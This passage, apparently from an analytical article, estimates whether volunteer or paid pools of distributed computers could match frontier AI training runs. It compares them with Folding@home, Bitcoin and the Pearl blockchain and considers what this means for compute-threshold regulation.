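Epoch AI put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The finished run averaged only about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 5,000 times less than Fairwater. Epoch AI's figure is close to the peak 8-bit speed of 24 peers with eight B200s each, so it is probably the chips' maximum speed.

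The frontier has also become harder to identify. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it dates from mid-2025. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of those models were among the most capable when released.

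The next table repeats the catch-up calculation from Covenant-72B for three versions of the frontier. The last column assumes that pools keep growing fivefold a year, as they recently have, and that frontier runs stop growing.

| Frontier run to match | FLOP | Gap | Years if pools grow 20× and the frontier 5× | Years if pools grow 5× and the frontier stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 210 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
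| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 plus 17 months of fivefold yearly growth | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10,000 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

A year after Epoch AI's forecast, the sum for Grok 4 still gives five years.

The first row may not cover Anthropic's strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more compute. He guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

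Even a pool that reached 10²⁶ FLOP would not have a model as good as Claude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figure to rapid progress in training methods, according to 机器之心. He adds that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also use it for experiments and synthetic data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes companies testing many training recipes before committing to a large run. A pool with enough chips for one run would still lack the results of the thousands of experiments behind it, unless somebody published them.

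### What volunteers have given

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Its computing power peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in spring 2020, when it was studying the coronavirus. Epoch AI notes that this was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3.

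This sum overstates the compute of a volunteer pool. Folding@home measures its speed by two methods, and 2.43 × 10¹⁸ is the larger result because it counts some single instructions on a graphics card as the several operations an ordinary processor would need. Long, who runs Pluralis, gives the peak as 1.2 × 10¹⁸, which halves the total. He also says that the peak was temporary and that normal capacity was much lower.

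The work was also far easier to share out than training. Each computer simulated its own piece of a protein's movement and sent back the result hours or days later, without exchanging anything with the other volunteers' computers. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the FLOP figure to AI. They estimate that 280,000 graphics cards supplied about 94% of that figure and 4.8 million ordinary processors supplied the rest. Each card therefore averaged about 8 trillion operations a second, typical of a mid-range gaming card of the time, which had too little memory for a large model.

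If those cards worked in chains of 100, with each chain holding one copy of a model, there would be 2,800 copies. By the same extrapolation from eight peers, training would then need nearly five times the usual compute. At the lower peak, the pool would do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful work in 100 days, less than DeepSeek-V3's training took, even if the cards lost no time to communication.

Holding the peak that long would be difficult. Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic and more than a million during it. The surge came from a worldwide emergency, when many people were at home and wanted to help, and it faded afterwards. Even at the peak, the 280,000 cards equalled only 0.2% of today's Steam computers, and some of them belonged to companies and universities.

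SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. More than five million people took part over the years, but by mid-2013 only about 145,000 computers were active, so sign-up totals are a poor guide to how many machines a pool could use on a given day. The project stopped sending out work in March 2020, partly because its staff had enough results to analyse and partly because managing the volunteers' work took so much effort.

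Volunteer projects have succeeded when the goal was easy to care about and joining meant installing one program. An AI pool would require more of its volunteers, who would need a recent graphics card, a good internet connection and long hours online. But they could use the finished model themselves, a benefit neither project offered.

### What payment has attracted

Bitcoin pays miners to run computers that compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, which secures the network. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, based on the network's speed of 943 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) a second and one mining company's estimate that each exahash a second of capacity costs $30 million to install. The same money spent on AI hardware would buy a site of about one gigawatt, which could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

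The comparison with Bitcoin shows how much money a payment scheme can attract, not how much AI hardware is available to join one. Bitcoin miners mostly use chips that can do nothing else, in industrial buildings with cheap electricity. A network that paid equally well for AI training would probably attract the same kind of investor and end up with purpose-built sites too.

Bitcoin looks larger when measured in electricity. Long put its average power use at about 17 gigawatts in 2022 and argued that Bitcoin alone had already assembled a hundred times more power than the largest centrally controlled pools of compute. Large AI sites have since grown, and mining equipment costs far less per watt than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, which is more than the whole Bitcoin network cost by the estimate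 above.

Pearl, a newer blockchain, tried to replace the puzzles with AI work. Its miners multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in running a language model, and Pearl's backers presented this as a way to earn coins from computation that AI companies needed anyway. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) found that the network was as fast as about 320,000 RTX 3090-class graphics cards and drew an estimated 112 megawatts, but produced no useful AI work.

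This happens because the network checks only that a miner multiplied the tables correctly. Miners choose the tables and can fill them with random numbers. Basu found no trace of AI software in the most popular mining program, and during mining the cards used too little memory to be holding a model of any size. Doing real AI work at the same time would slow mining by an estimated 10% to 30%. The network paid miners about $1.63 million a day for work that cost $1.54 million in rented cards, so a 10% loss of speed would have turned a small profit into a loss. Basu's own trial earned even less than these figures imply. Renting several RTX 3090s for about eight hours cost $5.70 and brought in coins worth 95 cents.

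Pearl still shows that payment can gather a lot of compute. By Basu's figures for an H100's mining speed, the network equalled 34,000 to 48,000 H100s, several times Salad's daily fleet. About 96% of the machines in a sample of 8,012 had speeds typical of consumer cards, although Basu inferred the type from speed alone and could not tell whether a card was in a home. In theory, 40,000 H100s at 30% of their peak could do 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The pool could do much less training than that, because training depends on a card's memory and internet connection, and mining barely uses either.

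Pearl also shows that a paying pool soon competes with other customers for cards. On Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting graphics cards, the share of cheap cards in use rose from 57% to 94% after the mining software came out in May 2026, so payment brought idle cards into use. Prices for those cards rose by 38% in two weeks. Prices for datacentre cards, which miners used less, rose by 15%, and Basu attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to Pearl. A pool that needed many more cards would have to pay even more for each.

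It is possible to check the work properly, since Covenant-72B's scoring system paid only for uploads that improved the model. That network attracted about 24 peers at a time. Both Covenant-72B and Pearl paid in coins, but the network doing useful work was far smaller. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strict checking, because Covenant-72B also required eight B200s per peer, which excluded most owners.

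### Cost and access against efficiency

Builders of pools argue that their inputs cost less. Long gives several reasons: owners have already bought the hardware, a computer at home needs no industrial cooling, and small sites can use cheap sources of power that would never support a large datacentre, such as landfill gas or surplus wind and solar. A slow card, or one that sits idle part of the time, also matters less because its owner bought it for something else.

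The cooling argument is the weakest of these. Long puts cooling at about 40% of a datacentre's operating costs, but Google reports that cooling and all other overhead add only about 9% to the electricity used by the computers in its datacentres. Gaming cards also need more electricity for the same work, since eight RTX 5070s match one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but together draw up to 2,000 watts, while the H100 draws 700.

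Home pools have a cost advantage because the owners have already paid for the hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on RTX 5070s, with every chip at 30% of its 8-bit peak, would use about 94 gigawatt-hours, which costs $14 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same run on rented H100s, also at 30% of peak, would cost between $69 million and $196 million at the lowest and median prices that Basu found on Vast.ai at the end of May 2026. On these figures, a home pool could pay the owners well and still be cheaper.

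Most of that advantage disappears once the penalty for many copies is included. Finishing in 100 days would take 156,000 cards running day and night. Arranged in chains of 100, they would hold about 1,560 copies of the model, and the extrapolated penalty is a little over fourfold. The electricity bill rises to about $59 million, not counting payments to the owners or the time cards spend waiting on slow links. The comparison therefore depends mainly on a penalty that researchers have measured only up to eight peers and that seems to shrink as models grow. If it turned out to be 1.5 instead of four, the builders would be right about cost. Companies that own their chips also pay less than the rental price, so a pool's cost advantage over them is smaller.

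Long argues that buyers flock to the best model, so a pool that could assemble more compute than any company would win even if each unit cost more. He also answers the objection that nobody will join before there is a useful model to share. He says a small pool can start by adapting existing open models to narrow tasks, such as cloning a voice or sharpening images, and grow from there. The pools that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning fit this pattern, but none has yet gone on to do a large pretraining run.

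Ege Erdil told *Transformer* in 2025 that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He thought several small datacentres might manage it, with some loss of efficiency. *Transformer* adds that the losses from spreading out must be considerable, because AI companies keep trying to build giant sites despite the difficulty of finding the electricity. Covenant-72B, a model of respectable size, has since been trained on strangers' servers, but these were datacentre machines, which is the case Erdil considered possible.

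Another difficulty for the builders is that large companies can quickly adopt any method that improves pooled training, as Kryś and colleagues point out. Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo is an example. A method that halves the communication needed for training helps both a pool of homes and a pair of gigawatt sites, so it doesn't by itself narrow the gap between them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. In *ImportAI 449*, he notes that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for frontier models. He can imagine pooled training producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while companies keep the largest models in their datacentres. Models for devices only need to fit on the device, so their makers would not have to catch up with the frontier.

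### What this means for policy

Pooled training weakens rules that rely on AI compute being concentrated in a few large datacentres, starting with the smallest models. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet limits which models these rules can reach, because any model small enough for a pool to train may come from outside those datacentres. It expects such models to lag behind the frontier, and many of them to be openly available to download.

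For now, such rules can still cover the largest models. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which, according to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a model as a frontier model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked governments to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. Pools would reach that level in about one year if their compute grew 20-fold a year, and in about two years if it grew fivefold.

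Better training methods may matter more than pools for compute thresholds. If leading companies can build some of their strongest models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fixed threshold misses capable models wherever the chips are. backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on tracking compute. Nesov replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that a model like Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best methods now known, far more than any internet pool has managed.

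Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to treat community pools separately from a company's own linked sites, because a pool may have no central coordinator to hold responsible. They note that no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote. They still expect large amounts of compute to be an advantage and chip export controls to remain relevant.

They take no position on whether pooled training is good on balance. It could spread dangerous abilities, but it could also give more people a say in AI and let hospitals or car makers train on private data without handing it over. They write that governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.
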